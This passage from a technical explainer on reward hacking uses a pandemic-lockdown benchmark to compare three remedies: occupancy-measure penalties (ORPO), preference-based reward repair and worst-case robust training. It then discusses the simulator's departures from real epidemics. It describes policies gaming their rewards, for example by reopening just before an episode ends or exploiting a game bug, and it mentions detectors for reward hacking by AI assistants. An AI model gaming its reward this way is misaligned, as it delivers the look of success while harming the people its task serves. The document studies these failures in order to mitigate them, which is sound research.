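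Other detection research has moved to language models. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models trained against written grading criteria. *RH-Detect* (2026) gives a language model the transcript of an AI assistant's work and asks for the probability that the user would want to flag it as a possible reward hack. An experimenter could do the same with a log of test results, hospital numbers and stages, but would also have to include the fact that this government objects to strict rules while its hospital is empty. Without that information, a log of an early lockdown followed by a mild epidemic would look like a success.

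## Comparing remedies for reward hacking in the pandemic task

Three methods tested on the pandemic task try to train a better policy despite the flawed proxy reward. The simplest penalises the policy for straying from a reference policy. Another uses comparisons between simulated runs to correct the proxy. The most cautious trains the policy to do well under the worst true reward that is still consistent with the proxy.

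### Penalising different actions or different situations

Laidlaw and colleagues subtract from the proxy return a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy. The penalty, like their detectors, can compare either the two policies' actions or their occupancy measures. Chatbot developers normally penalise differences in actions. The two comparisons are equivalent when a chatbot gives a single response to a single prompt, but they can differ in an epidemic, where each action affects later conditions.

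Laidlaw and colleagues prove that an action penalty cannot guarantee a good result, because small differences in action can add up. In the important part of their counterexample, a policy starts in one state and can move to another, from which it never returns. The true reward is 1 in the first state and −1 in the second, and the proxy has these the wrong way round. (In two further states the rewards agree, which keeps them positively correlated overall.)

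The reference policy leaves the good state with probability 1 − δ at each step, where δ is the discount factor, and a rival policy leaves with twice that probability. If δ is 0.99, the probabilities are 1% and 2%, yet the rival spends about a third less time in the good state. As δ approaches 1, the difference in actions shrinks towards zero while a substantial loss of true reward remains. However steeply the designers scale the action penalty, in some version of this example the rival's gain in proxy reward exceeds the penalty.

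### A lower bound on the true return

A penalty on occupancy measures does come with a guarantee. If the proxy has correlation *r* with the true reward under the reference policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi,R_{\text{true}})-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R_{\text{true}})}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,R_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R_{\text{proxy}})}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

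The left side is the policy's improvement on the reference in true reward, measured in standard deviations. The right side takes the improvement in proxy reward and subtracts an allowance for how differently the two policies spend their time. The chi-squared divergence measures that difference:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\left(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\right)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

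Dividing by μ_ref gives extra time in a situation more weight if the reference policy rarely gets there. The bound holds only if the new policy stays within situations that the reference policy sometimes enters.

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The rescaled proxy minus *r* times the rescaled true reward then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, switching from the reference policy to another can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Applying this to the difference limits how far the proxy can rise without the true reward rising too, and rearranging gives the bound.

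The invented example with four kinds of day, where *r* was 0.73, illustrates the bound. The table adds a cautious policy that is like the reference policy except that many people are ill on three days in ten instead of four.

| | Reference policy | Cautious policy | Proxy-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, few ill (days in ten) | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Open, many ill | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Strict, many ill | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
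| Strict, few ill | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Gain in proxy reward | 0 | 0.45 | 1.30 |
| χ² | 0 | 0.045 | 2.92 |
| Lowest possible change in true reward, by the bound | 0 | +0.23 | −2.01 |
| Actual change in true reward | 0 | +0.45 | −1.70 |

The proxy-trained policy gains almost three times as much proxy reward as the cautious one. But it also makes strict days with few people ill six times as common as they are under the reference policy, and these days account for 2.5 of its χ² of 2.92. The bound guarantees an improvement for the cautious policy but not for the proxy-trained one. A designer can check whether an improvement is guaranteed using the proxy returns, χ² and *r*, without knowing the true reward on any particular day.

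The bound leads to a training objective that uses only the proxy:

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi,R_{\text{proxy}})-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

Here λ is the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the growth rate of infections. In the example, λ is about 1.48, so the penalty is 0.31 for the cautious policy, which gains 0.45, and 2.52 for the proxy-trained policy, which gains 1.30.

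Copying the reference policy exactly makes the right side of the bound zero, so a policy that maximises the right side cannot do worse than the reference, but it may do no better. For every value of *r* between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy would improve both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. The condition on new situations can also rule out good policies. If a town's reference policy never closes anything before the hospital fills, the bound gives no guarantee for closing early, even if residents would welcome it.

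### Estimating the penalty with a discriminator

To estimate the penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues use the same kind of network as in their occupancy detector. This network, called a discriminator, learns to tell the current policy's situations from the reference policy's. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\ln\!\left(1+e^{-d(s,a)}\right)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\ln\!\left(1+e^{d(s,a)}\right)\right]$$

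where d is the network's output, which should be high for the current policy's situations and low for the reference policy's. The output that minimises this loss is the logarithm of μ_π/μ_ref, which is the ratio the penalty needs. For a strict day with few people ill in the example above, a perfect discriminator would output ln 6, or about 1.79.

Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats four steps:

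1. Run the current policy and the reference policy in the simulator.
2. Train the discriminator on situations from both.
3. Use its output to estimate χ², and subtract a penalty from the proxy reward at each step.
4. Update the policy with PPO on the adjusted rewards.

The penalty at each step is λeᵈ/√χ², up to a constant. Laidlaw and colleagues also try the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual choice for chatbots, which gives a penalty of λd. The first penalty rises much more steeply for situations that are rare under the reference policy but common under the current one. If a situation is 100 times as common under the current policy as under the reference, eᵈ is 100 but d is only 4.6.

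The algorithm caps the exponential penalty because a discriminator error can make it extremely large. In the pandemic task the cap is 0.1, slightly more than the proxy reward's standard deviation of 0.08. Without a cap, numerical errors stopped the training. The cap's exact value mattered little, since making it ten times larger or smaller changed the median true return only from −10.68 to −10.73 or −10.77. Updating the policy before the discriminator lowered the median further, to −11.51.

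Laidlaw and colleagues show that the discriminator's output came close to the exact ratio in the insulin task. This result is encouraging for the pandemic task but not conclusive, because a pandemic observation has more than three times as many values as an insulin observation.

### What the penalties achieved

The table gives the median true return over five seeds for each penalty at its best strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. The reference policy scores −12.26, training on the proxy without a penalty gives −29.57, and training on the true reward gives −2.65.

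| What the penalty compares | Chi-squared | KL | Share of the gap to the true-reward policy closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | None; 1% |
| States visited | −10.68 ± 0.15 | −10.24 ± 0.54 | 16%; 21% |
| States and actions together | −11.17 ± 0.17 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | 11%; 6% |

Every penalty in the table prevents the collapse to −29.57, but with an action penalty the town does only about as well as it did under the reference policy. Weak action penalties left medians between −17 and −36, and strong ones kept the policy within about 0.2 points of the reference. None of the 21 strengths that Laidlaw and colleagues tried both prevented reward hacking and produced a worthwhile improvement.

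Comparing only states worked best, perhaps because it lets the policy choose a different action as long as the resulting state is familiar. But the best result recovers only about a fifth of the gain from training on the true reward. A designer who started from this reference policy would avoid serious harm but would still be far from a good policy.

The bound also does not cover the version with the best score, which uses KL divergence over states alone. The bound uses chi-squared divergence, which can be large even when KL divergence is small. Laidlaw and colleagues extend the bound to states alone only for rewards that do not depend on the action. The pandemic rewards penalise changes of stage, so they depend on the action unless the state also records the previous stage.

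KL's lead over chi-squared in this row is weak evidence against the paper's general finding that chi-squared performs as well or better. The gap of 0.44 is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL result across seeds. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried 14 strengths for KL and only seven for chi-squared, so KL had more chances to get a high best score by luck. Chi-squared scores higher when the penalty covers states and actions together.

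A badly chosen strength also did less harm with chi-squared than with KL. With a chi-squared penalty on states, six of the seven strengths gave a median better than the reference, and the weakest strength gave −12.59. With KL, every strength up to 0.006 led to reward hacking, with medians from about −31 to −58, while every strength from 0.012 upwards gave a modest improvement, with medians between −11.03 and −10.24. This sensitivity is a problem because designers have no obvious way to set the strength.

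The formula for the penalty strength λ helps only if the designers know the correlation *r*. The pandemic proxy has a standard deviation of 0.08, so the formula gives λ = 0.08√(1 − r²). The best chi-squared penalty on states had a strength of 0.016, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.98.

With KL on states, a penalty ten times stronger than the best still gave a return of −10.50. This is hard to explain, because an overwhelming penalty should make the policy visit the same states as the reference, and its return should approach −12.26. The cap may be responsible, because it limits how much a stronger penalty can do. Some of the improvement may therefore come from details of the training rather than from a better balance between the proxy and the penalty.

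### Repairing the proxy with preferences

A penalty leaves the flaw in the proxy and tries to keep the policy away from it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* changes the reward instead. Its method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), adds a learned correction *g* to the proxy at every step:

$$R_{\text{repaired}}=R_{\text{proxy}}+g$$

Each round begins by training a policy on the current reward, which in the first round is the original proxy. In the pandemic task, the method then pairs each of 79 runs of that policy with each of 79 runs of the reference policy, giving 6,241 pairs. It computes a preference for each pair from the true reward, using the formula for inconsistent answers described earlier, rather than asking people. Finally, a neural network learns the correction from all the preferences collected so far.

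The network minimises a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(g)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(R_{\text{proxy}}+g)+\frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\left[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\right]+\frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2$$

Here g(τ) is the total discounted correction over a run τ. D⁺ contains the pairs that the original proxy ranks correctly, and D⁻ contains the rest. The first term is the standard loss for learning from preferences, which is large when the repaired reward ranks runs differently from the preferences. The second term penalizes any correction to the runs in D⁺. The third penalizes changing the score of the preferred run in each D⁻ pair, so the way to fix such a pair with the smallest penalty is to lower the score of the worse run.

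The choice between lowering one run's reward and raising the other's affects which policies training tries next. Suppose late restriction is the reference policy in the earlier example of early and late restriction. Suppose also that a third, untried policy imposes one brief, well-explained closure.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return | Repaired by lowering early | Repaired by raising late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
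| Early restriction | −5 | −13 | −12 | −5 |
| Brief closure | −7 | −8 | −7 | −7 |
| Late restriction (reference) | −9 | −10 | −9 | −2 |

Training on the proxy produces early restriction, but the preferences favour late restriction. Lowering the reward for early restriction and raising the reward for late restriction both put the two in the right order, with the same margin. After the first repair, training next produces the brief closure, which is better than the reference policy, while after the second it produces a copy of the reference policy. The paper describes the same problem in its tomato-watering task, where the standard loss led the robot to overvalue whatever the reference policy did.

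PBRR can also stop too soon. Suppose a fourth policy had a proxy return of −8 and a true return of −6. Once training has found the brief closure, the proxy ranks it above the reference and the preferences also favor it, so the second term discourages further change and the fourth policy is never tried. The paper gives a similar example and describes an extra exploration step for such cases, but the experiments omit this step because it is impractical for complicated rewards. The paper's theoretical limit on how much reward the method loses while learning depends on that step, so the limit does not apply to the pandemic results.

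The loss works best when the proxy overestimates reward, as it does when it leaves out a penalty. To avoid relying on this condition, the method weakens the second and third terms as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows. The paper reports that PBRR still matched or beat the alternatives when it started from proxies that did not overestimate reward.

### How reward repair compared with the alternatives

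The paper compares PBRR with five other methods:

| Method | Starts from the proxy | Learns from preferences | Penalises straying from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-constrained PPO | Yes | No | Yes |
| Online RLHF (reward learned from scratch) | No | Yes | No |
| Online state constraint | No | Yes | Yes |
| Residual reward model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Residual reward model with state constraint | Yes | Yes | Yes |
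| PBRR | Yes | Yes | No |

State-constrained PPO is Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Online RLHF trains several reward networks and collects preferences on the pairs of runs where their predictions differ most. The residual reward model also selects uncertain pairs, but it learns a correction to the proxy, as PBRR does. PBRR differs from it by making comparisons with the reference policy's runs and adding two terms to the loss.

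In the pandemic task, PBRR scored substantially higher than all five alternatives after two corrections, which took 12,482 preferences. By the end of the experiment, it had matched or beaten each of them and had beaten the reference policy. Its results were also steadier, while some of the other methods got worse as they received more preferences. That would be a serious problem for a designer who cannot see the true reward and so cannot tell when to stop.

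These results are averages over only three seeds. The paper reports that PBRR beat every alternative by a statistically significant margin in at least one round, and that no alternative beat it after the first round of preferences. Significance in at least one round is a weak standard, because comparing five alternatives over several rounds gives many chances for a significant difference, and a lead in an early round does not imply one at the end. The evidence that PBRR learns faster is better than the evidence that it reaches a higher final score.

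The comparison with state-constrained PPO may also slightly overstate PBRR's advantage. The paper uses a KL penalty on states with a strength of 0.06 and describes this as the best setting in Laidlaw and colleagues' pandemic results. But in their full results, 0.06 gives −10.71 and 0.12 gives −10.24. That difference is within the variation between seeds, so using 0.12 instead would probably not change the ranking.

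Two further experiments test which parts of PBRR matter. Replacing PBRR's loss with the standard one made the results less stable and lowered the average true return. Residual reward models given the new loss still needed more preferences than PBRR in the pandemic task. So the comparison with the reference policy and the extra terms both seem to help. When pandemic policies were trained on the repaired reward for longer than during the repair, their true return stayed the same or improved. This is a useful check because a repair that had only hidden the flaw might have failed under further training.

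At a minute each, the 12,482 preference comparisons would take a person more than 200 hours, and each comparison involves two simulated runs, each covering more than six months. But fewer comparisons could be enough, because each round's 6,241 pairs come from only 158 runs. A person with perfectly consistent opinions could rank those runs with roughly a thousand comparisons, and that ranking would determine the preferred run in every pair.

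### Training for the worst case

PBRR asks for more information about the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* assumes that no more is available, and looks for a policy that does as well as possible whatever the true reward turns out to be:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\ J(\pi,R)$$

The set ℛ contains every reward function that, under the reference policy, has correlation *r* with the proxy and a fixed mean and standard deviation. The inner step finds the function in ℛ that gives the current policy its lowest return, and the outer step improves the policy's return under that function. The mean and standard deviation do not affect which policy is best, so the paper sets them to 0 and 1.

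The inner step looks hopeless, since ℛ contains infinitely many functions, but it has an exact answer. The worst reward keeps the required correlation with the proxy and otherwise gives low scores to the situations that the current policy visits more often than the reference policy does. Substituting that reward leaves a problem with no inner step:

$$\max_\pi\ \ r\,z_\pi-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})-z_\pi^2}$$

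Here z_π is the policy's average proxy reward after rescaling the proxy to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The expression is also a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, in standard deviations, if, as before, the policy never enters a situation that the reference policy never enters. In such situations, the correlation does not limit how low the true reward can be.

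This objective closely resembles ORPO's, but it subtracts z_π² from the divergence, so it does not penalize the part of the policy's change that the higher proxy reward accounts for. It also weights the penalty more heavily when the correlation is low. Relative to the rescaled proxy, the penalty's strength is √(1 − r²)/r, compared with √(1 − r²) in ORPO. At a correlation of 0.73 these are 0.93 and 0.68, and at 0.3 they are 3.2 and 0.95.

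In the example with four kinds of day, the new bound guarantees the cautious policy an improvement of at least 0.32, compared with 0.23 under the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues. For the proxy-trained policy, the new bound limits the loss to 1.70 and the earlier one to 2.01, and the actual loss was 1.70. The new bound is so close to the actual loss because the true reward in this example is almost the worst possible one. It differs from the proxy only on strict days with few people ill, where the proxy-trained policy spends its extra time.

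The paper also has a linear version of its method, for designers who know what the true reward depends on but not how much each part counts. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the search for the worst case covers only the possible weights. In the pandemic task, suitable features would be infections, the stage of restrictions, changes of stage and political cost. This makes the policy less pessimistic, because the search excludes rewards that no weighted sum of the features could produce. Designers can also inspect the worst-case weights. If most of the weight falls on political cost, the policy is most exposed to public opposition.

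The linear version can fail if the list of features is incomplete. If the designers forget political cost, as they did in the proxy, the true reward is not in the set and the guarantee no longer applies. The general version avoids this problem because its set includes rewards that depend on features nobody listed.

The paper reports that both versions earned better worst-case returns than ORPO in every task it tested, including the pandemic task. They also had higher average rewards and varied less across a wide range of correlations between the proxy and the true reward. The advantage in worst-case return is partly due to training, because these methods train on that quantity and ORPO does not. It matters to a designer who does not know the true reward, but it does not show that the policy would earn more on the benchmark's own true reward. That reward is only one member of the set, and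 a policy trained for the worst case across the set may earn less on it.

Both ORPO and the worst-case method also depend on estimates of how often each policy reaches each situation. The paper finds that robustness depends critically on how accurate these estimates are, so a poor discriminator could undermine the guarantee even if the designers have the right value for the correlation.

### What the designers need to know

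| Method | What the reference policy must provide | What else the designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy penalty | Experience of the situations a good policy would reach | The correlation *r*, or another way to set the penalty |
| Reward repair | Runs to compare with the trained policy's | Preferences between thousands of pairs of runs |
| Worst-case training | Experience of the situations a good policy would reach | The correlation *r*, and a list of features for the linear version |

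Of the three methods, reward repair is least affected by a poor reference policy. The policy trained on the repaired reward can move as far from the reference as the preferences allow, and the paper reports that PBRR still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was randomly initialised. With the other two methods, training can safely improve very little if the reference policy never produces good situations.

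The correlation may be the hardest value to supply, because calculating it requires the true reward. Designers could ask officials to score a sample of days from the reference policy's runs and compare those scores with the proxy. If they did this for 50 unrelated days and found a correlation of 0.73, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.57 to 0.84 by the usual approximation. Over that range, the strength of the worst-case penalty falls from about 1.45 to 0.65, so the designers could easily be much too cautious or not nearly cautious enough.

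Readers cannot rank the three methods from their published scores. The pandemic task is the best shared task for comparing Laidlaw and colleagues' results with those in the reward-repair paper, because both use the same reference policy. In the insulin, traffic and tomato tasks, the reference policies differ, so similar-looking scores start from different baselines. Even in the pandemic task, the repair paper trains each policy for fewer than half as many rounds. It also plots means over three seeds on a scale from the reference policy to the true-reward policy, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues report medians over five seeds as raw returns. The 21% from the best state penalty therefore cannot be placed on the repair paper's plot. The fairest comparison of state-constrained PPO and PBRR is within the repair paper, where both have the same training budget.

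Worst-case returns are on yet another scale. They are measured in standard deviations of an unknown reward under the reference policy and change with the assumed correlation, while −10.24 is a return on one particular true reward. Converting a worst-case return to the scale of that true reward would require the true reward's mean and standard deviation under the reference policy, and the result would still be the lowest return the policy could earn rather than its actual return.

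## Where the simulator departs from a real epidemic

Experimenters use simulated returns to judge whether a policy exploits its reward and whether it would work in practice. The first question can be answered by calculation within the simulator, so realism matters to it only when someone concludes that the same proxy reward would cause the same failure in a better model or a real city.

A simulator error threatens that conclusion if it changes how the policies rank. In the invented example, the true return was −13 for early restriction and −10 for late restriction. If the simulator understates the health penalty for both policies by 4 points, the corrected returns are −17 and −14, and early restriction still does worse. If it understates the penalty by 4 points only for late restriction, that policy's return falls to −14. Early restriction is then better on both rewards, so there is no reward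 hacking. Either error would mislead a city that relied on the simulator to judge whether its hospital had enough capacity.

### Uncertain parameters

CovidSim, the Imperial College London code that informed British policy in March 2020, has 940 input parameters. When 19 influential parameters vary together within plausible ranges, the spread in predicted deaths, relative to their average, is about three times the relative spread in the inputs in one scenario and twice in another. In the scenario with stronger control, the average prediction is almost double the forecast from the standard settings, and unlikely outcomes reach five or six times that forecast. The UK's recorded deaths still fall outside the predicted ranges, so uncertain parameters cannot be the only problem.

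Three inputs account for between half and two-thirds of the variation in CovidSim's output: the latent period, the delay before suspected cases isolate, and the effectiveness of social distancing. The last two describe how well interventions work, which a lockdown policy depends on. *VECMAtk* (2020) analyses a different simulator, the Flu And Coronavirus Simulations, for the London borough of Brent. Across 15,121 combinations of six inputs, five inputs had a significant effect on deaths in the first twenty days.

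A model's structure can be wrong as well as its parameter values. In a COVID-19 simulation, *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026) replaced even mixing with a contact network, which raised the peak by 14.9% and added 8,855 deaths. Making illness more severe raised the peak by only 8.1% but added 31,100 deaths. How much an error matters therefore depends on what the reward is based on. The change in severity would barely affect a reward based on infections but could greatly affect one based on hospital overload.

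In the 1,000-person town, whether a policy works can depend on the parameters chosen. Early estimates of R0 ranged from 2.24 to 3.58. Restrictions that cut transmission by 60% lower the reproduction number to 0.90 if R0 is 2.24, so the epidemic shrinks, but only to 1.43 if R0 is 3.58, so it keeps growing. This uncertainty casts direct doubt on the claim about how the policy would perform in practice. It could also reverse the verdict on reward hacking, because the health benefit of restricting early depends on whether the restrictions can stop the epidemic.

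An experimenter can check whether the result depends on the simulator's parameters by drawing 100 plausible sets of them and running the proxy-trained policy and the reference policy under each. If the proxy-trained policy earns less true reward than the reference policy in 95 of the 100 sets, the conclusion that it performs worse is fairly secure, even if the returns vary widely. Both policies should face the same parameters in each comparison, because otherwise a severe epidemic in one run could hide the difference between them.

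Parameters should also vary together. *Reward Engineering for Spatial Epidemic Simulations* changes one at a time, for instance when it compares trained agents with three simple baselines at four infection rates. This misses interactions between parameters, which account for roughly 10 to 20% of the variation in CovidSim. Finding out what policies training would produce under new parameters requires retraining under each set, which takes far more computing time than running finished policies.

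### How people respond to risk

Residents of PandemicSimulator follow their routines and the rules. Real people also stay at home because they are afraid, whatever the rules say.

Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026), in *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, tested what this difference does to decisions. They prompted a language model, GPT-5 nano, to act as the mayor of a city of one million and set business restrictions every week for a year. The city follows an SEIR model with the transmission rate

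$$\beta = 0.2\,(1-0.8G)\,b\,\epsilon,\qquad b=\frac{1}{1+0.0005\,C}$$

where G is the level of restrictions from 0 to 1, C is recent daily cases and ε is random daily noise. In a simpler version of the city, the public does not react and *b* is always 1.

People stay infectious for ten days on average, so R0 is 2. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the mayor in the simpler city has to set restrictions at about 63% to stop infections growing. In the city with a cautious public, 2,000 cases a day are enough to stop the growth without restrictions, because *b* falls to one half.

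Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan compared the basic mayor with three variants, running each ten times in each city. Some variants received a short explanation of how epidemics and restrictions affect each other, and some decisions were the average of ten separate answers.

| Mayor | Total cases if the public does not react | Total cases if the public reacts |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, with explanation | About a third below the basic mayor | About a third below |
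| Ten answers averaged, no explanation | About a third above | Slightly above |
| Ten answers averaged, with explanation | About half | About a third below |

In both cities, all the mayors tightened restrictions as cases rose and relaxed them as cases fell. With a cautious public, total cases were much lower, and cases and reductions in transmission varied less between mayors. The mayors' case forecasts were also less consistently related to their own previous restrictions, presumably because the public's reactions made the effect of restrictions harder to see.

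The choice of mayor mattered less when the public could make up for a slow one. A reward-hacking test without public reactions may similarly exaggerate the difference between two policies. Every mayor started afresh, so the experiment does not show how well a policy tuned to one city would work in the other. The explanation also differed slightly between the cities, so the public's reactions may not account for the whole change.

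Public caution could remove the reward hacking. In the invented example, late restriction has a health cost of 5 and an economic cost of 4, and early restriction scores −5 on the proxy. If frightened residents protected themselves well enough to bring that health cost below 1, late restriction would score higher on the proxy than early restriction, and training would no longer favor the early policy.

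An ordinary sensitivity analysis can miss the effect of people changing their behaviour in response to cases. In *DEpiABS* (2026), an agent-based epidemic simulator, behavioural parameters are in a second tier of influence, along with those for the course of the illness. But people who respond to cases can offset a change in policy, and varying a fixed level of caution does not reproduce that response.

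Simulated people can also behave unrealistically because they learned their habits under different rules. *A Microscopic Pandemic Simulator for Pandemic Prediction Using Scalable Million-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained simulated residents in a world with no government control and then placed them under strict control. The outcome was very different than when residents were trained under strict control from the start. Training them for another twenty episodes under the new rules removed most of the difference. Testing a policy that imposes unfamiliar restrictions may therefore require simulated residents who can adapt to them.

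### Compliance and fatigue

In PandemicSimulator, people are as likely to ignore the rules after six months as on the first day. *SL-BiLEM* (2026) tested how well estimates of compliance carry over to later periods, using 47 observations from one agency in an Illinois schools dataset. Reusing the earlier estimates gave results 20% worse than calibrating directly to the later period when that period came soon afterwards, and 58% worse when it was more distant. Leaving compliance out gave results 132% worse. An outdated estimate was still better than none, but testing a policy over six months requires more than an estimate of compliance from the first few weeks.

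Suppose strict rules would cut the town's transmission by 80% if everyone obeyed, and the effect shrinks in proportion to compliance. With an R0 of 2.5, infections start to grow again once compliance falls below 75%. A policy that relies on long restrictions would then fail in practice, even if it earned an excellent return in the simulator.

How fatigue with restrictions would affect the reward-hacking verdict depends on which published description of the pandemic failure is right. Fatigue would count against a policy that keeps restrictions high at low infection rates, possibly even on the proxy reward. It could favour a policy that restricts early and briefly over one that restricts late, because the late policy would need people to obey strict rules for longer.

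### New variants

A variant that spreads 50% more easily raises the town's reproduction number under 60% restrictions from 1.0 to 1.5, and infections that had been steady start doubling about every 15 days. A policy trained on a single disease may have learned a fixed level of restrictions that no longer works. Fading immunity causes a similar problem. In *Simulate, Reason, Decide*, the peak was 22.3% higher when immunity waned after 180 days than when it lasted.

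The opposite error is also possible. In *Multi-Objective Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control*, Wan, Zhang and Song (2020) repeated their COVID-19 experiment with the parameters of the 2009 influenza pandemic, which had an R0 of about 1.4. Strict suppression became more expensive relative to the other policies. Their planner can adapt because it re-estimates the disease's parameters every seven days before choosing a measure. The pandemic benchmark instead tests a trained network with fixed weights.

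Variants mainly make the claim about practice less certain. The political term is missing whichever variant is spreading, though a more dangerous one could justify early restriction despite the political damage.

### Late and biased tests

PandemicSimulator models incomplete testing, but real case counts also arrive late. Wan and colleagues allow an average of nine days between a person becoming infectious and being isolated as a confirmed case. In the open town, infections grow by a factor of 2.8 in nine days, so a government that treats a nine-day-old figure as current sees only about a third of the infections. Wan and colleagues' planner simulates the missing days before it acts. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan gave their mayors accurate weekly counts, which they list as a limitation of their study.

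A steady bias in case counts does less damage than a changing one. If tests always find half of all infections, a policy can learn what a given count means. If a city then runs short of tests and finds only a quarter, the count is half what the policy expects, and the policy reacts about six days late because infections take that long to double.

Poor data threaten both claims. With the data delays of a real epidemic, the larger network in Pan and colleagues' experiments might be unable to impose restrictions so early, which would reduce the political cost that marks it as a failure. The policy would then pass the test because it had become less capable, and the hospital could be worse off.

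### Crude models of the economy and politics

*On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues, 2025) uses a more detailed penalty for restrictions than PandemicSimulator does. Each day of full lockdown adds 800 points multiplied by the number of consecutive days the lockdown has lasted, to reflect the growing burden. Twenty consecutive days add up to 168,000 points before weighting, while two ten-day lockdowns separated by ten days without measures add up to 88,000, because the count resets to zero.

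A controller can therefore lower its cost by splitting a lockdown in two, even if ten open days would not let a restaurant recover from the first ten closed ones. Iannucci and colleagues call their cost function illustrative and expect policymakers to replace it. In a reward-hacking test, the proxy and the true reward might both include this cost, and a policy that exploited it would then score well on both.

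In the pandemic benchmark, the political cost has no effect on the epidemic, and residents who resent the rules keep obeying them. In a real city, resentment might reduce compliance and increase infections. If those infections raised the health cost of early restriction from 2 to 7 in the invented example, the proxy return of early restriction would fall to −10, below the −9 of late restriction. A proxy without a political term would then rank the two policies correctly, because its health term would reflect the political damage.

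Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan name elections, lobbying, legal limits and public backlash among the constraints that their simulation leaves out. Better political modelling could make the proxy look less flawed, or more flawed if, for example, early action turned out to lose a government an election. Of all the simulator's gaps, this one bears most directly on the reward-hacking claim, since only the political term makes the early-restricting policy a failure. It could also undermine the claim about practice, because a government may be unable to impose the recommended restrictions.

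### Policies that exploit the simulator

A policy can also profit from a simulator's mistakes or limits, and this can raise its proxy and true returns together.

The end of a run offers one such opportunity. Suppose the 1,000-person town has been under restrictions and still has 10 people exposed and 10 infectious. Both rewards subtract one point a day for each infectious person and five points for each day of restrictions. Reopening just before the run ends has these effects:

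| Days open before the end | Restriction points saved | Extra infection points lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.6 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 25 | 8.9 | 16.1 |
| 8 | 40 | 31.0 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 50 | 55.8 | −5.8 |

Under these rewards, the best time to reopen is five days before the end of the run. The run then stops with about 36 infected people in the town instead of 20, and the score doesn't count the infections they would cause later. Discounting makes the last days count for less, but it shrinks the gains from reopening as well as the losses, so there is still an incentive to reopen just before the end.

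A policy can time a reopening to just before the end of a run only if the date can be inferred from its observations, which is why Colas and colleagues hide the date. Other observations may still reveal it, such as a case count that always follows a similar course. Experimenters can check for this by running a policy trained on 192-day runs for 240 days and looking for an unexplained reopening around day 187. They can also leave the final restrictions in place after the run and count infections for another month or two.

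If nobody enters the simulated town from outside, a policy can keep restrictions in place until the last infected person recovers and then lift them permanently. In a real town with an R0 of 2.5, a single infected visitor has about a 60% chance of starting a new outbreak, if recovery is equally likely on any day. With one such visitor a month, the chance of getting through six months without an outbreak is about 0.4%. A policy that earns an excellent true return in the simulator this way would almost certainly fail in a real town.

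Published cases of a trained epidemic policy exploiting a simulator flaw are hard to find. The closest analogy in the reward-hacking literature comes from the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane along a river. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents earned a high reward by exploiting a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the game kept running.

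### Replaying past measures

One way to test a simulator is to give it the measures a government took and compare its output with the real epidemic. Iannucci and colleagues did this for England from August 2020 to June 2021. They gave their model, which adds vaccination and intensive care to the SEIR states, the actual restrictions and vaccination numbers for 300 days.

The average simulated curve follows the real intensive-care figures closely through the peaks and troughs. Iannucci and colleagues judge the fit from a plot and give no measure of error. They describe the figures as admissions, but the data are occupied beds, which vary more smoothly from day to day. They also estimated the transmission rates from data that include the same 300 days, so the close fit does not show that the model could have predicted this period.

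Wan and colleagues estimated their model from the first 12 days of data for six Chinese cities and prior estimates from other research. They then predicted confirmed cases up to day 120 under the measures each city took. The 99% prediction bands usually contained the observed counts, but they should have contained nearly all of them.

Even a perfect prediction under past measures would leave the model untested under measures nobody took. Suppose a government locked down only when many people were ill. Two models could explain the same history. In model A, lockdown cuts transmission by 60%. In model B, it cuts transmission by only 20%, and people who see many others ill cut it by a further 50% through their own caution. Starting from an R0 of 2.5, the models give these reproduction numbers:

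| Situation | In the historical record? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, few ill | Yes | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Locked down, many ill | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
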